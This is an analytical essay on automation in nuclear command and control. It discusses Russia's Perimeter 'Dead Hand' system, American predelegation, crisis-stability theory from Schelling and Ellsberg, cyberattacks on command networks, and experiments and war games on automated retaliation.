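With automation, the leader makes some of the decisions that a large staff used to make. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher calls the president the final check on the military, the intelligence agencies and their machines. Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 American commitment that people will control nuclear use, considers inaccurate information the main danger of AI in nuclear systems. That commitment is only as good as the information the president receives. If software settles the analysts' disagreements before the president sees them, he loses a warning that the evidence is weak.

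Other decisions move to the people who set the rules in advance. Israel used the Lavender system in Gaza to search databases for suspected combatants. Early reports claimed that its operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think that was probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the most important human decision was choosing that threshold. With well-calibrated software, 1,000 targets at 90 percent confidence would include about 100 mistakes, and at 95 percent about 50. An analyst could reject a name but could not change the threshold that had put it on the list.

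Nuclear planners already apply a required probability of damage to thousands of targets. Software adds more settings of this kind and makes them less visible. Somebody has to choose how strong an infrared signal must be before it counts as a missile, which reports a search leaves out, and how the screen displays an uncertain result.

Private companies make some of these choices. Palantir supplies Maven to the United States and sold NATO a version in 2025, and Arab News reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for military contracts. A supplier's engineers select training data, write default settings and issue updates. They can object during development, with more time and technical knowledge than any duty officer will have. But they must do so months or years before a crisis, without knowing the situation in which their choices will matter. An officer who finds the software's output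 strange during a crisis is unlikely to reach the person who could explain it, and the company may treat the details as trade secrets.

The extent of automation in nuclear command is easy to overstate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that 250 separate systems support the president's nuclear authority, and the Pentagon is replacing many of them. Dumbacher writes that most of the upgrades replace analog equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning, though she expects exceptions in planning, intelligence and early warning. There is no public evidence that Palantir, OpenAI or Anthropic supplies software that judges whether a missile warning is real.

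### The case for fewer hands

For much of the nuclear age, reducing the number of people who could use nuclear weapons was a safety measure. Truman took control of them partly to restrain his generals, and Wellerstein finds that through the 1960s presidents several times held back military advisers who were readier to use them. Beginning in the 1960s, engineers fitted weapons with electronic locks so that people who physically controlled them could not fire them without a code. Blair described the danger to Slate's writer, saying that as a missile officer he had worked out how to launch at least 150 missiles without authorization.

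Members of a group convened by the Washington think tank CSIS worried that requiring a second official's consent could slow the response to an attack and make American threats less credible. An enemy might try to kill that official first, or the two officials might disagree while missiles were in the air. Additional people are not always more cautious, either. Wellerstein notes that individual members of Congress have often been more warlike than the president.

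Responsibility is also clearer when one person decides, because in a staff of 2,000 everyone can assume that somebody else has checked. But automation may not make responsibility clearer. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told Arab News that people remain responsible for mistakes made with AI but may no longer feel responsible, and that this could make them more willing to use force. A president who followed a program's advice could blame the program, the officers who configured it or the company that sold it.

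Most of the argument for involving fewer people concerns those who can launch weapons. A launch officer with a key adds some risk of an unauthorized launch, but an analyst who can only report that the radars show nothing does not, though he may cause a delay or be wrong. A state can therefore tightly restrict who can launch its weapons and still keep many people who can question a warning.

The history of false alarms suggests that the people who assess warnings matter most. The officers who doubted the computers in 1979, 1980 and 1983 worked in warning centers and command posts, and none of them needed a launch key to object. No launch crew has ever received a genuine order to fire in response to a false alarm, so nobody knows how many would refuse.

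## Automatic retaliation and the case for and against it

If only one person may order a nuclear launch, an enemy who kills that person first might escape retaliation. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear such a "decapitation" in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. They responded with Perimeter, an automatic retaliation system often called the Dead Hand. Such a system launches missiles, or gives someone else the authority to launch them, when its sensors indicate that an attack has landed and the leadership is silent.

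### How Perimeter works

Much of the early public evidence comes from Bruce Blair. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system and with American officials who confirmed key details. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, describes the larger command system around it. Together with a summary by two political scientists, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, these accounts give the following sequence:

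1. The leadership activates the system by sending a "preliminary command." It contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and without it the reserve command posts cannot transmit a launch order. Normally the leadership would send it only after the warning system had detected a missile attack.
2. Sensors for radiation, seismic shock and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
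3. The system checks whether it still has contact with the General Staff in Moscow. As long as it does, the command posts wait for an order.
4. If there have been explosions and contact is gone, the authority to launch passes to officers in a protected bunker.
5. Command rockets take off, carrying radio transmitters. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they send launch orders to the missile fields below.
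6. Missiles in the surviving silos receive the signal and launch without any action by their crews.

Blair wrote that missiles on trucks would also fire automatically. Podvig describes automatic launch only for missiles in silos, although he says later command rockets could also send the order to mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

On November 13, 1984, Soviet forces tested the sequence with real missiles. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. That rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile, which left its silo and flew to Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, but the test seemed unremarkable. Perimeter entered service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still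 Active and Being Upgraded*.

The leaders in Moscow can prevent a launch by not activating the system, or by staying alive and in contact. Once contact with them is lost, only the officers in the bunker can stop it. The silo crews have no part in the decision, unlike American crews, who must turn their keys to launch.

### Whether a fully automatic version exists

Hoffman writes in his book that Soviet officials considered a fully automatic system but chose one that left the last step to duty officers. This differs from the popular legend, in which a computer decides by itself to destroy the world. Blair also found that people had a role, but a small one. He wrote that a small team would carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated.

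Podvig cites a Soviet document showing that the military did not run Perimeter in an automatic mode at the time. The document contains a complaint that a proposal to introduce such a mode was getting too little attention. Even under that proposal, the system would have become automatic only in a crisis.

However, the Soviet Union apparently built a system that could launch without a human decision. Victor Khalin, a retired general who helped upgrade one of the system's command posts after 2005, has written that it can work "both in automated and in automatic mode." Podvig says this capability already existed in the 1980s. The evidence does not suggest that anyone ever left the system in automatic mode.

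Podvig doubts that it matters much at this stage whether an officer or an automatic circuit orders the launch. An officer deep in a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on is little different from a wire connecting the light to the launch circuit. He worries more about automating the assessment of early warning and the decision whether to send the preliminary command.

One incident suggests that people can be a better safeguard than this comparison implies. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces, wrote in his book on nuclear command that the forces' command center once sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognized the error. But Moscow could still correct the mistake. Officers in a bunker who had lost contact with Moscow and whose sensors indicated nuclear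 explosions would have much less reason to suspect an error.

### The command post in the Urals

In September 2026, three news organizations published an investigation of a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on millions of procurement documents. The documents showed large deliveries of building materials to the site between 2018 and 2024, as Esina's *Russia Has Modernized the Perimeter Nuclear Retaliation System* (2026) reported in the Russian government's newspaper.

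The investigation is good evidence of a major upgrade but not of a reactivation. Podvig objected that Russia had never turned the system off, and The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) put his objection in its headline. A poster the journalists found shows that construction began in 1982 and that the post had been operating for some time before the upgrade. The post is also one of several reserve posts, some of which are aircraft. Russia still has command rockets at Yurya, northeast of Moscow, and has replaced the old ones with a version of a modern ICBM.

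Experts disagree about why Russia upgraded the post. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thought Russia was worried about growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at Norway's military academy, pointed to America's use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Podvig considers it normal for a nuclear power to maintain a command post that can survive an attack.

Klare cites Russian media accounts that Perimeter uses some form of AI. That is possible, but Khalin's reference to an "automatic mode" is not evidence of it. Checking for activation, explosions and lost contact requires only a few fixed rules, which 1980s electronics could handle.

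### How the United States prepared for the loss of its leaders

The United States relied more on giving people authority in advance, called predelegation. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Blair wrote that the conditions resembled Perimeter's because commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national authorities and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He called this America's version of the doomsday machine. In 1993 he presumed the arrangements were still in force and urged the president to revoke them.

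American forces also had airborne command posts and command rockets. From 1961 to 1990, the Strategic Air Command always kept an aircraft called Looking Glass in the air with a general on board. From the late 1960s, its crew could launch Minuteman missiles by radio if the underground crews were dead. Until 1991, the Air Force also kept a few missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. These did the same job as the Soviet command rockets, but they broadcast an order to crews, who still had to carry it out, while the Soviet rockets could fire the silo missiles directly.

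A general with predelegated authority can consider circumstances that no designer foresaw. If one bomb exploded in an American city and the telephone lines failed, he could ask whether any missiles had been in flight and whether another explanation was likely. But he could also misjudge the situation, or use his authority when the conditions for using it had not been met. Perimeter's rules are less vulnerable to an officer's ambition or panic, but only the officers in the bunker can make allowance for an unusual case.

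### The argument that it lets leaders wait

Yarynich thought Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. In 2009 he told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that the system was "very, very nice" because "we remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," according to History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*. Yarynich and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, said it was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. Zheleznyakov said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads," according to a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*.

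A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning had a reason to launch on warning, because if he waited and the attack was real, he might die before he could order retaliation. Perimeter let him send the preliminary command and wait instead. If the alarm was false, nothing would explode, Moscow would stay in contact, and the missiles would remain in their silos.

Under the decision rule for launch on warning, assured retaliation could change whether a leader should launch. If launching in error would be 10 times as bad as waiting during a real attack, the threshold is 91 percent, so a warning that is 93 percent likely to be real would justify a launch. If assured retaliation makes waiting only a tenth as bad as before, the threshold rises to 99 percent, and the leader should wait.

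Perimeter might not make waiting much less risky. It protects the leader's ability to send an order, but it can send that order only to missiles that have survived. A leader who expected to lose most of his silos would still have a reason to hurry.

The argument is sound in principle, but the evidence that Perimeter made Soviet leaders more willing to wait is thin. It comes from insiders who were defending their own system, and no Soviet leader is known to have waited because of it. To wait, a leader would also have to trust a system that nobody could fully test.

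### False activation and the timing of the command

Perimeter is harder to trigger by mistake than a system that launches on warning, because it waits for explosions. Suppose the leadership has activated it during a crisis. To use invented numbers, the chance that the sensors falsely report explosions is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that contact with Moscow fails is 1 in 100. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000.

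But a single event could satisfy both conditions. Ron Rosenbaum asked in Slate in 2007 whether an accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in Russia could set the system off. If the bomb destroyed the General Staff's headquarters, the sensors would correctly detect an explosion and the loss of contact would be real. The only error would be attributing the explosion to an enemy attack. If the chance of such an event during the crisis were 1 in 10,000, it would be ten times as likely to cause a mistaken launch as the two separate faults.

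The best protection against this is to leave the system inactive. If the leadership sends the preliminary command only after a missile warning, a terrorist bomb on an ordinary day will not trigger retaliation. The Soviet proposal for an automatic mode would have removed that protection because, as Podvig understands it, the leadership would have sent the command when the crisis began, without waiting for a missile warning. If conventional fighting had then cut communications with Moscow, one nuclear explosion, even an accidental one, could have triggered retaliation.

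A system like Perimeter should prevent more mistaken launches than it causes. If it reduced the chance that a leader would launch on a false warning during a crisis from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, it would be worth having only if its own chance of causing a false launch was below 1 in 200. Nobody outside Russia has the data to make this comparison. Activating Perimeter after a missile warning, with officers in the bunker, is probably safer than launching on the warning itself. Activating it for a whole crisis is much harder to defend, especially without the officers.

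### Why the system stayed secret

In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but fails to announce it in time. Strangelove points out that a secret machine cannot deter anyone. If the Soviet Union meant Perimeter to deter the United States, it made the same mistake. Blair made the system widely known only in 1993. In 2009, when Thompson told the former CIA director James Woolsey about it, Woolsey answered, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

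Secrecy weakens Yarynich's argument much less. If Perimeter was meant to let Soviet leaders wait, only they had to know about it. His explanation therefore fits the secrecy better than deterrence does, although the military may also have kept quiet from habit or to protect the system from attack.

Russia has since used the system's reputation. The commander of its rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed. In the summer of 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, reminded President Trump how dangerous the "legendary 'Dead Hand'" could be. Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la “Mano Morta”* recounts that Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to what he called appropriate areas. It is unclear whether the remark made Trump more cautious, if that was Medvedev's aim.

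### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin proposed an automated American response system in August 2019. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were leaving American leaders too little time to respond. They warned that the existing command system might not act fast enough, and that an enemy who believed this might be tempted to strike.

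Lowther and McGiffin borrowed the name "Dead Hand" for their article, but their proposal may have gone further than Perimeter, which waits until nuclear weapons have exploded. They wanted a system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" fast enough to overcome the shortage of time, which suggests that it could act while the attack was still on its way. If so, it could launch on a false alarm, the main weakness of launch on warning, without a president who could doubt the alarm.

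O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed their account of the threat weapon by weapon. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary ICBM warhead, but it is slower over long distances, so it gives leaders more time. The Poseidon torpedo could destroy a port but could not reach the nuclear command in inland Nebraska. O'Brien conceded that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but one that has existed for decades.

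That last answer is his weakest, because an old danger can still be serious. But automation would not help much against that danger either. Cruise missiles are dangerous mainly because radar may not detect them, and a computer cannot respond quickly to an attack that its sensors have missed.

O'Brien also doubted that AI could understand a nuclear crisis. Lowther and McGiffin had pointed to a computer's success at the board game Go, but both players in Go can see every piece. An enemy would feed false information to American sensors before a war and destroy some of them once it began. If the system treated the loss of sensors as an attack, it might launch by mistake, but if it ignored the loss, it might fail to respond to a real attack.

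He did want AI to help analysts. In 1962, American intelligence photographed the Soviet ship Aleksandrovsk at a naval base where the Soviet Union stored nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software that connected them in October could have warned Kennedy's advisers that an invasion force might face nuclear weapons.

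O'Brien suggested cheaper ways to deal with the danger of decapitation. The government could build more mobile command posts and let the president's aircraft refuel in the air, which would give him extra hours to decide. It could also send submarines to sea with a "letter of last resort," like those British prime ministers write by hand to tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Like Perimeter, the letter provides for retaliation after a leader's death, but the commander who reads it can first try to find out what has happened.

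These remedies remove most of the reasons for an American dead hand. They would not help if a missile killed the president without warning, but predelegation or a letter could cover that situation without giving the decision to a machine.

### Making a threat that nobody can withdraw

A different argument for automation is that a person's power to override makes nuclear threats less credible. A state may threaten to use nuclear weapons if its rival crosses some line. But if the rival can destroy it in return, carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so the rival may expect the state's leader to back down. The rival may also doubt a threat to retaliate after a devastating attack, because retaliation would kill millions and save nobody.

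The economist Thomas Schelling studied how a state can gain by giving up control. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve because the first no longer can. An automatic launch system could make a nuclear threat credible in the same way. An enemy has reason to doubt a threat that depends on people, since a leader, a general or an officer in a bunker might relent at the last moment. A machine that nobody can stop removes that doubt, which is why the system is deliberately designed without an override.

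Schwartz and Horowitz ran three preregistered experiments to test whether such threats work. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, President Putin gave NATO an ambiguous warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In the second, he explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that Russia's AI would launch automatically, and that American and British intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

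The first experiment, in September 2023, included 800 members of the British public. After the ambiguous threat, 35 percent thought Russia would more likely than not use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent.

Participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would launch than when Putin would decide. They also rated the risk of accidental nuclear use more than 13 points higher. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing the line when a computer would launch, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin would decide. Automation did not significantly change how threatening they found Russia or how they felt about military spending and nuclear disarmament, although explicit threats in general hardened their views on all three.

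The second experiment, in February 2024, involved about 1,060 members of the public and used milder wording. It left out the statements that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision, because a real automated system might well include an override. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but it no longer made them significantly less willing to cross the line.

The third experiment, in October 2024, tested 117 members of the British Parliament with the milder wording. Each read both explicit threats, in random order.

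| Average answer from members of Parliament | Ambiguous threat | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Risk of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The politicians did not find the automated threat significantly more credible, or more likely to cause an accident, than the non-automated one. Yet it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. In the second experiment, by contrast, automation affected credibility but not willingness to act. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence for an advantage of automation somewhat inconsistent.

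They offer two explanations for the politicians' answers. The politicians may have been less certain about what a computer would do and preferred not to find out, or they may have thought a machine's threat would be easier to use as an excuse for backing down. Both are plausible, but the result may also be partly due to chance. The difference was 0.18 points on the 7-point scale, and the reported tests seem to be one-sided, which makes it easier for a small difference to count as statistically significant.

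There is much stronger evidence that explicit threats had more effect than ambiguous ones, as they did in all three experiments. None of the experiments tested Perimeter's purpose, which is to retaliate for a nuclear attack. In them, Putin threatened to use nuclear weapons first if met with a conventional response.

The scenario also left out the hardest practical problem, which is convincing a rival that no one can stop the system. Participants learned from their own intelligence agencies that it was on. In practice, it is harder to see whether a launch program has an off switch than to see a steering wheel fly out of a car window. A leader would have good reason to claim that the system was beyond his control while secretly keeping a way to stop it, and a rival who suspected this would have less reason to give in. A state would therefore have to prove that it had given up the power to override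 in order to gain Schelling's advantage. The benefit Yarynich described requires only ensuring that someone could retaliate, so a state could gain it while keeping people who were able to refuse.

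## How automated forces on two sides affect stability in a crisis

The effect of a dead hand, like that of most military measures in a crisis, depends on how the rival responds. Two states can push each other toward war even with careful officers in charge on both sides, because each reacts to what it sees the other doing. A crisis is stable if neither side would gain by striking first and neither fears that the other is about to strike.

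### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could become victims of their expectations about each other. Each may strike because it fears being struck, and each knows this about the other, which makes both more afraid. Schelling compared the growth of this fear to a "multiplier."

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, worked out how afraid a state would have to be. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, defined a "critical risk," the probability of being attacked at which striking first and waiting look equally good:

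critical risk = (value of no war − value of striking first) / (value of no war − value of being struck first)

Suppose that a state assigns a loss of 0 to peace, 80 to striking first and 100 to being struck first. The critical risk is 80/100, so the state strikes if it puts the chance of being struck above 0.8. This is the same decision rule as for launch on warning, with C at 80 and B at 20. If new technology reduces the loss from striking first to 60, perhaps by finding more of the enemy's missiles before they can launch, the threshold falls to 0.6.

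Each side knows that the other's threshold has fallen too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each side starts with a 20 percent estimate that the other will attack for reasons of its own, then adds half of what it thinks the other's estimate of being attacked is. Its estimate rises from 20 percent to 30, then to 35, and settles at 40, far below the old threshold. With the new technology, each side expects the other to act on less fear, so suppose it adds 70 percent instead of half. The estimate now rises from 20 percent to 34, 44, 51, 55, 59 and 61, which is past the new threshold. Both sides now prefer to strike, although neither has become more hostile.

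Ellsberg's example was a plan to put medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Soviet forces could destroy these missiles in a surprise attack, so they would add little to American retaliation but a great deal to an American first strike. The United States would have more to gain by striking first and the Soviet Union would have more to lose by waiting, so both thresholds would fall, even though any new American weapon seemed to strengthen deterrence. Missiles on submarines have the opposite effect because they survive an attack. Ellsberg warned that a state with a low critical risk could rationally strike on ambiguous evidence of the kind any warning system occasionally produces.

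By the same reasoning, having fewer missiles can make a crisis less stable, contrary to the usual advice on disarmament. Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a limit on missiles should take account of how many would survive an attack. If each side has 200 missiles and an attacker destroys half of the other's, 100 remain to retaliate. With 20 on each side, only 10 would remain, and an attacker might risk retaliation on that scale.

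Ellsberg made only modest claims for his formula, calling it "a machine for asking useful questions." History also gives some reason to doubt that fear alone starts wars. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites a 1995 article by Dan Reiter subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen." But in most earlier crises leaders had days to reconsider, rather than the minutes a missile attack would leave them.

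### One side's precaution is the other side's warning

A state that fears an attack starts its bombers' engines, sends up its airborne command posts and moves submarines out of port. These steps protect its forces, but it would also take them before attacking. The rival's sensors can detect the movement but not the reason for it.

In June 1980, a failed chip caused a false alarm that sent American bomber crews to their aircraft. The Pentagon had seen no rise in Soviet readiness. When reporters asked whether a false alarm could set off a series of alerts on both sides, Assistant Secretary of Defense Thomas Ross answered, "I'm going to duck that question." Other officials could not promise that such a series would never happen. Borning compares the danger to the summer of 1914, when the European powers' mobilizations set one another off.

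Borning therefore treated the two countries' warning systems and nuclear forces as a single interacting system. He thought that in calm periods it had enough human checks to absorb one error, or perhaps a few. In a crisis, the two halves affect each other more strongly because each side watches the other more closely and has forces ready to respond. Testing either half alone would not reveal this problem.

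### Four reports in one night, November 1956

The best-known example comes from the scholar Paul Bracken, whose account Borning retells. In the first days of November 1956, Soviet troops were crushing an uprising in Hungary, and Britain, France and Israel were at war with Egypt over the Suez Canal. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, had threatened London and Paris with rockets. On the night of November 5, four reports reached American commanders:

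| Report | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Unidentified jets over Turkey | A flock of swans |
| 100 Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria | An official escort for the Syrian president |
| A British bomber shot down over Syria | The bomber had mechanical trouble |
| A Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles | A scheduled exercise |

Each report made the others more believable. Fighters over Syria could explain the lost bomber, and a fleet leaving the Black Sea suggested that Soviet forces were preparing for war. General Andrew Goodpaster, a White House aide, reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's operations plan, which then consisted of one massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

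The four reports were probably not a pure coincidence, because the crisis itself made false evidence of war more likely. In a tense week, more aircraft and ships are moving, and a radar operator is more likely to mistake birds for jets.

Declassified records show how hard it was to interpret even accurate reports that year. Maloney (2026), in *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back*, writes that the Soviet Union moved 60 medium bombers and 35 light bombers to Hungary, Poland and East Germany on August 18. American intelligence detected the move but generally could not distinguish bombers equipped for nuclear weapons from the others. Maloney writes that the intended audience could have been Britain and France, the Soviet Union's restless allies, or NATO. When the Soviet armed forces cancelled all leave in September, the CIA took this as a signal about Suez, although Poland was also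 close to revolt.

Leaders in 1956 had time to slow events down, and sometimes did. In late August, President Eisenhower suspended reconnaissance flights along the Soviet border for six days to avoid an incident that could make matters worse. According to TIME's *Foreign Relations as Day Follows Night* (1956), NATO publicly answered Bulganin on November 13, when its commander, General Alfred Gruenther, described the alliance's power to retaliate in a statement the White House had authorized.

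Visible alerts can also be useful. During the crisis, 72 American B-47 bombers, at least half of them carrying nuclear weapons, flew a major operation in the Arctic. Maloney argues that the nuclear forces on both sides helped resolve the crisis. If he is right, a system that suppressed every alert would deprive leaders of a way to warn each other. Alerts are dangerous when no leader chose them or when a rival misreads them.

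### How a delay can break the loop

Suppose that a fault on side A produces a false warning, and A's officers need six minutes to recognize the warning as false. Each side's computers raise its alert level one minute after they detect a threat. A goes on alert at minute 1, and B follows at minute 2. A detects B's alert and raises its own level again at minute 3, and by minute 6 each side has raised its level three times. A's officers then discover the fault, but too late to help much, because B's forces really are on alert and A's sensors are detecting them correctly.

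Now suppose B's officers take ten minutes to check before they raise their alert. A goes on alert at minute 1, finds the fault at minute 6 and stands down. When B's officers finish checking at minute 11, A is no longer on alert, so they have no reason to raise B's alert.

An engineer who examined only side B would see no benefit in those ten minutes and would probably recommend removing the check. B's sensors were working, its reading of A's alert was accurate, and its forces would have been ready sooner without the delay. The benefit appears only when someone examines both sides together, because a delay on one side is enough to stop the loop.

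The delay has to last longer than the error, and the side that made the mistake must visibly stand down. A state can safely wait only if its forces would survive a surprise attack, which is why Ellsberg's submarines matter here too. A state with vulnerable bombers has a strong reason to automate the step where a pause would help most.

Horowitz and colleagues describe the problem as "tight coupling," in which one action directly causes the next and leaves little time or opportunity for people to intervene. Automation tends to tighten the coupling within each state's forces. When two such states face each other, one action can set off a chain of responses on both sides before officers on either side have time to intervene.

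### Attacks on the command network

A rival can also interfere with the command system. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, describes three ways a cyberattack could lead to nuclear use. A state might strike deliberately because it expects to lose control of its weapons, or because it has disabled its enemy's. It might escalate inadvertently after mistaking an attack in a conventional war for the start of a nuclear one. Or a weapon might go off by accident because an attack has disrupted communications or because forces are on high alert.

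Schneider argues that the shape of the network affects which of these is most likely:

- A few large hubs that serve only nuclear forces give an attacker the most confidence that one blow would work, and so the strongest temptation to strike deliberately.
- A few large hubs that also serve conventional forces make inadvertent escalation most likely, because an attacker may want to disable them for ordinary military reasons.
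- Many small hubs shared with conventional forces are hard to disable, but they are so complicated that accidents become the main danger.
- Many small hubs reserved for nuclear forces resist attack best, but they are expensive and inefficient.

These remain hypotheses from network theory because researchers have no public dataset of attacks on nuclear command to test them against. They help clarify how the American warning system has changed. The old satellites had few other duties, while the newer sensors also serve conventional forces and send their data through shared processing centers. Blinding a satellite would gain an attacker little compared with corrupting one of these centers.

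Schneider considers attacks on trust in data the most dangerous kind. They are also the most direct threat to the human power to override. An officer who learns that an intruder may have altered the warning data has grounds to reject any warning, including a true one. If he suspects that the second sensor's data are also false, he has nothing left to check the warning against.

A nuclear force's weak points may lie far from its missiles. In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, Avin and Amadae (2019) point to communications satellites, logistics software and the simulators that planners use to test strategies. Governments protect these systems less carefully because they do not regard them as nuclear. An attacker may strike a satellite without knowing that it also carries nuclear orders, while the owner sees an attack on its nuclear deterrent. Machine learning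 adds another weakness, because an enemy can design inputs that the software reliably misclassifies.

Taking secret control of another state's nuclear command would be extremely hard. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, is more concerned that an attempt would cause confusion and miscalculation during a crisis. Merely suspecting an attempt might be enough for a small nuclear power to strike first. Under its 2022 nuclear law, North Korea threatens a preemptive strike if it judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming.

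Studies of past cyber operations, war games and surveys have mostly found that cyberattacks do not make crises more violent, perhaps because the damage is usually temporary and people react to it less emotionally than to bombs. This may not hold for an attack on nuclear command, a question one group of researchers tried to answer with a game.

### A war game with 580 players

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 people play the same crisis in 115 teams, at places including the Naval War College, Stanford and Sandia National Laboratories. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of "Our State." In the first scenario, its equally strong nuclear-armed neighbor, "Other State," stirred up an uprising in a border region and took the region over. In the second, Other State invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

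The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an "exploit," a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching for an unknown length of time. Some had a "vulnerability," meaning they learned that Other State had the same weapon to use against them. The rest had both or neither.

| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
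|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

Only the exploit lowered the threshold for striking, although by Ellsberg's formula both treatments should have. An exploit improves the outcome of striking first, and a vulnerability worsens the outcome of being struck. Among teams with a vulnerability and no exploit, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained. Some said they doubted their own weapons would work. That still fits the formula, since a state that cannot rely on its missiles to launch also has less to gain by striking first.

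Players were also more confident in the exploit than their instructions justified. The researchers described both cyber weapons in nearly identical, uncertain language, yet teams tended to trust their own and play down the enemy's. In the second scenario, just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

The vulnerability created a different danger, because many teams that had it tried to ensure retaliation by giving launch authority to lower commanders or to machines. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another would put its command system on "an autonomous level." A third told lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to inform Other State of this. A fourth would announce that every nuclear site could retaliate if the country lost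 the war.

Each plan was a defensible precaution for the team that wrote it, but the plans are more alarming if they face each other. The teams never played against an opponent, but most of those with an exploit used it in the second scenario, often because they considered it covert and less likely to escalate. If the opponent had been under the third team's orders, using the exploit would have started a nuclear war. The opponent's commanders might also have mistaken an ordinary breakdown for an attack.

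The evidence on automation is weaker than the evidence on the exploit. Schneider and colleagues quote the plans but do not report how many teams chose automation or predelegation, so it is unclear how much the vulnerability increased the use of either one. The figures for nuclear use also rest on few cases. If the four conditions were about equal in size, 21 and 11 percent are roughly six and three teams. Still, if the exploit made no difference, all nine teams would fall on the same side, either with the exploit or without it, only about once in 250 times.

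The researchers deliberately gave players an unrealistically powerful cyber weapon, which they thought unlikely to work except against a highly centralized network. Only about 15 percent of the players called themselves cyber experts, and a similar share called themselves nuclear experts. Real leaders might be more careful, or they might get the same overconfident advice from their own specialists. Players were strongly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Even in the second scenario, 91 percent of teams did not use them, and one player reported being "overruled and impeached" for proposing to do so.

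### Whether AI would make a crisis more dangerous

AI could change each number in Ellsberg's formula, and analysts disagree about whether it would raise or lower them. Horowitz and colleagues see three main dangers. Armed forces may have to fight at machine speed, which leaves less time to stop an unintended escalation. People may trust the machines too much. And AI may help a state find the submarines and mobile missiles that its rival depends on for retaliation.

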